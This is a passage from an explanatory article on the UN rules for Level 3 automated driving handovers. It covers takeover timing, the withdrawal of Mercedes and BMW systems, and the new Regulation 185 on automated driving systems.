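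Fixed rules are also easier to learn. A driver who has been through the sequence once knows roughly what to expect, even in a hired car from another manufacturer. If a planner adapts its messages, the driver might get a chime one day and a shaking seat the next without knowing why. The regulation contains no evidence that drivers learn the sequence, but the argument is plausible.

Fixed times take little account of where the car is. A request 470 metres before the exit may come just as other cars are changing lanes to leave the motorway. The regulation requires that a request not endanger anyone and leave "sufficient time" for a safe transition, but it doesn't specify how a manufacturer should choose where to make the request. A planner could issue the request two kilometres earlier, on a straight stretch with light traffic, or choose a route with fewer handovers for a driver who responded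 slowly last time.

These two approaches are mostly compatible, because most of the regulation's limits are minimums. A sensible design would treat them as constraints that the planner must always meet, much as Friday's users could forbid certain actions before the software compared the rest. The planner would then choose the route, the place and any extra time beyond the minimum. It would lose some freedom near the deadline, where the driver's behaviour is hardest to predict and modelling mistakes would do the most harm.

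The regulation could also help improve the planners' models, because it requires each car to record when and why it issued a request, how the driver turned the system off, and whether the car began a minimum risk manoeuvre. These records would include drivers who weren't expecting a request, a group missing from most simulator studies. But the timestamps only have to be accurate to within a second, which is coarse for takeovers that often last three seconds, and national law determines who may see the data.

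### The cars that had to follow these rules

In 2025, only Mercedes-Benz, BMW and Honda had Level 3 production models on the road, according to Kelley Blue Book's *Level 3 Autonomy in a Car Quick Facts*. The first two have since withdrawn their systems from new cars:

| System | Conditions of use | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot (S-Class and EQS) | In the United States in 2024: heavy traffic, by day, on certain motorways in California and Nevada | Suspended in January |
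| BMW Personal Pilot L3 (7 Series) | Germany only, up to 60 km/h, on motorways with separated carriageways | Dropped from the model updated in April |
| Honda Sensing Elite | Limited availability | Unclear |

The American conditions come from Fortune (2024). Drive Pilot was the first system of its kind on sale in the United States. Dnistran describes its withdrawal as temporary in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*. BMW charged €6,000 for its system, according to heise online's *Autonomous Driving*. S&P Global reports that Joachim Post, BMW's head of development, said in March that the company would return to Level 3 if it found a viable business model.

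Cars already sold may keep the function for a while, but this can depend on online services as well as hardware. According to BMW Group's launch announcement, Personal Pilot L3 is tied to services that are valid for two years.

BMW's system remained limited to 60 km/h, although the regulation had allowed 130 km/h since 2023. A faster system would have needed longer-range sensors and the ability to change lanes during a minimum risk manoeuvre. TechInsights' *BMW's L3 Retreat* (2026) also argues that BMW's handover problem was "managed rather than solved", but this is a consultancy's opinion, and BMW's own explanation is about demand and cost.

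### A second regulation for automated driving

In June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted a broader regulation on automated driving systems. The regulation, number 185, covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light four-wheeled vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). electrive's *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported in July that it would come into force about a month later and typically apply to Level 4 and above. Manufacturers have to run a safety management system and demonstrate their vehicles' performance in simulations, on test tracks and in driving trials.

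Regulation No. 157 continues alongside the new regulation. A proposed supplement, voted on at the same June meetings, would exempt lane keeping systems already approved under the new regulation, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026). This suggests that a manufacturer could seek approval for a motorway system under either regulation.

The forum also considered a companion regulation for worldwide use. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), it requires a *safety case*, a documented argument that the system can perform the whole driving task safely. It also requires manufacturers to monitor their cars after sale. A manufacturer with a planned handover could include its model of the driver in the safety case and then compare the predicted response times with those of its customers.
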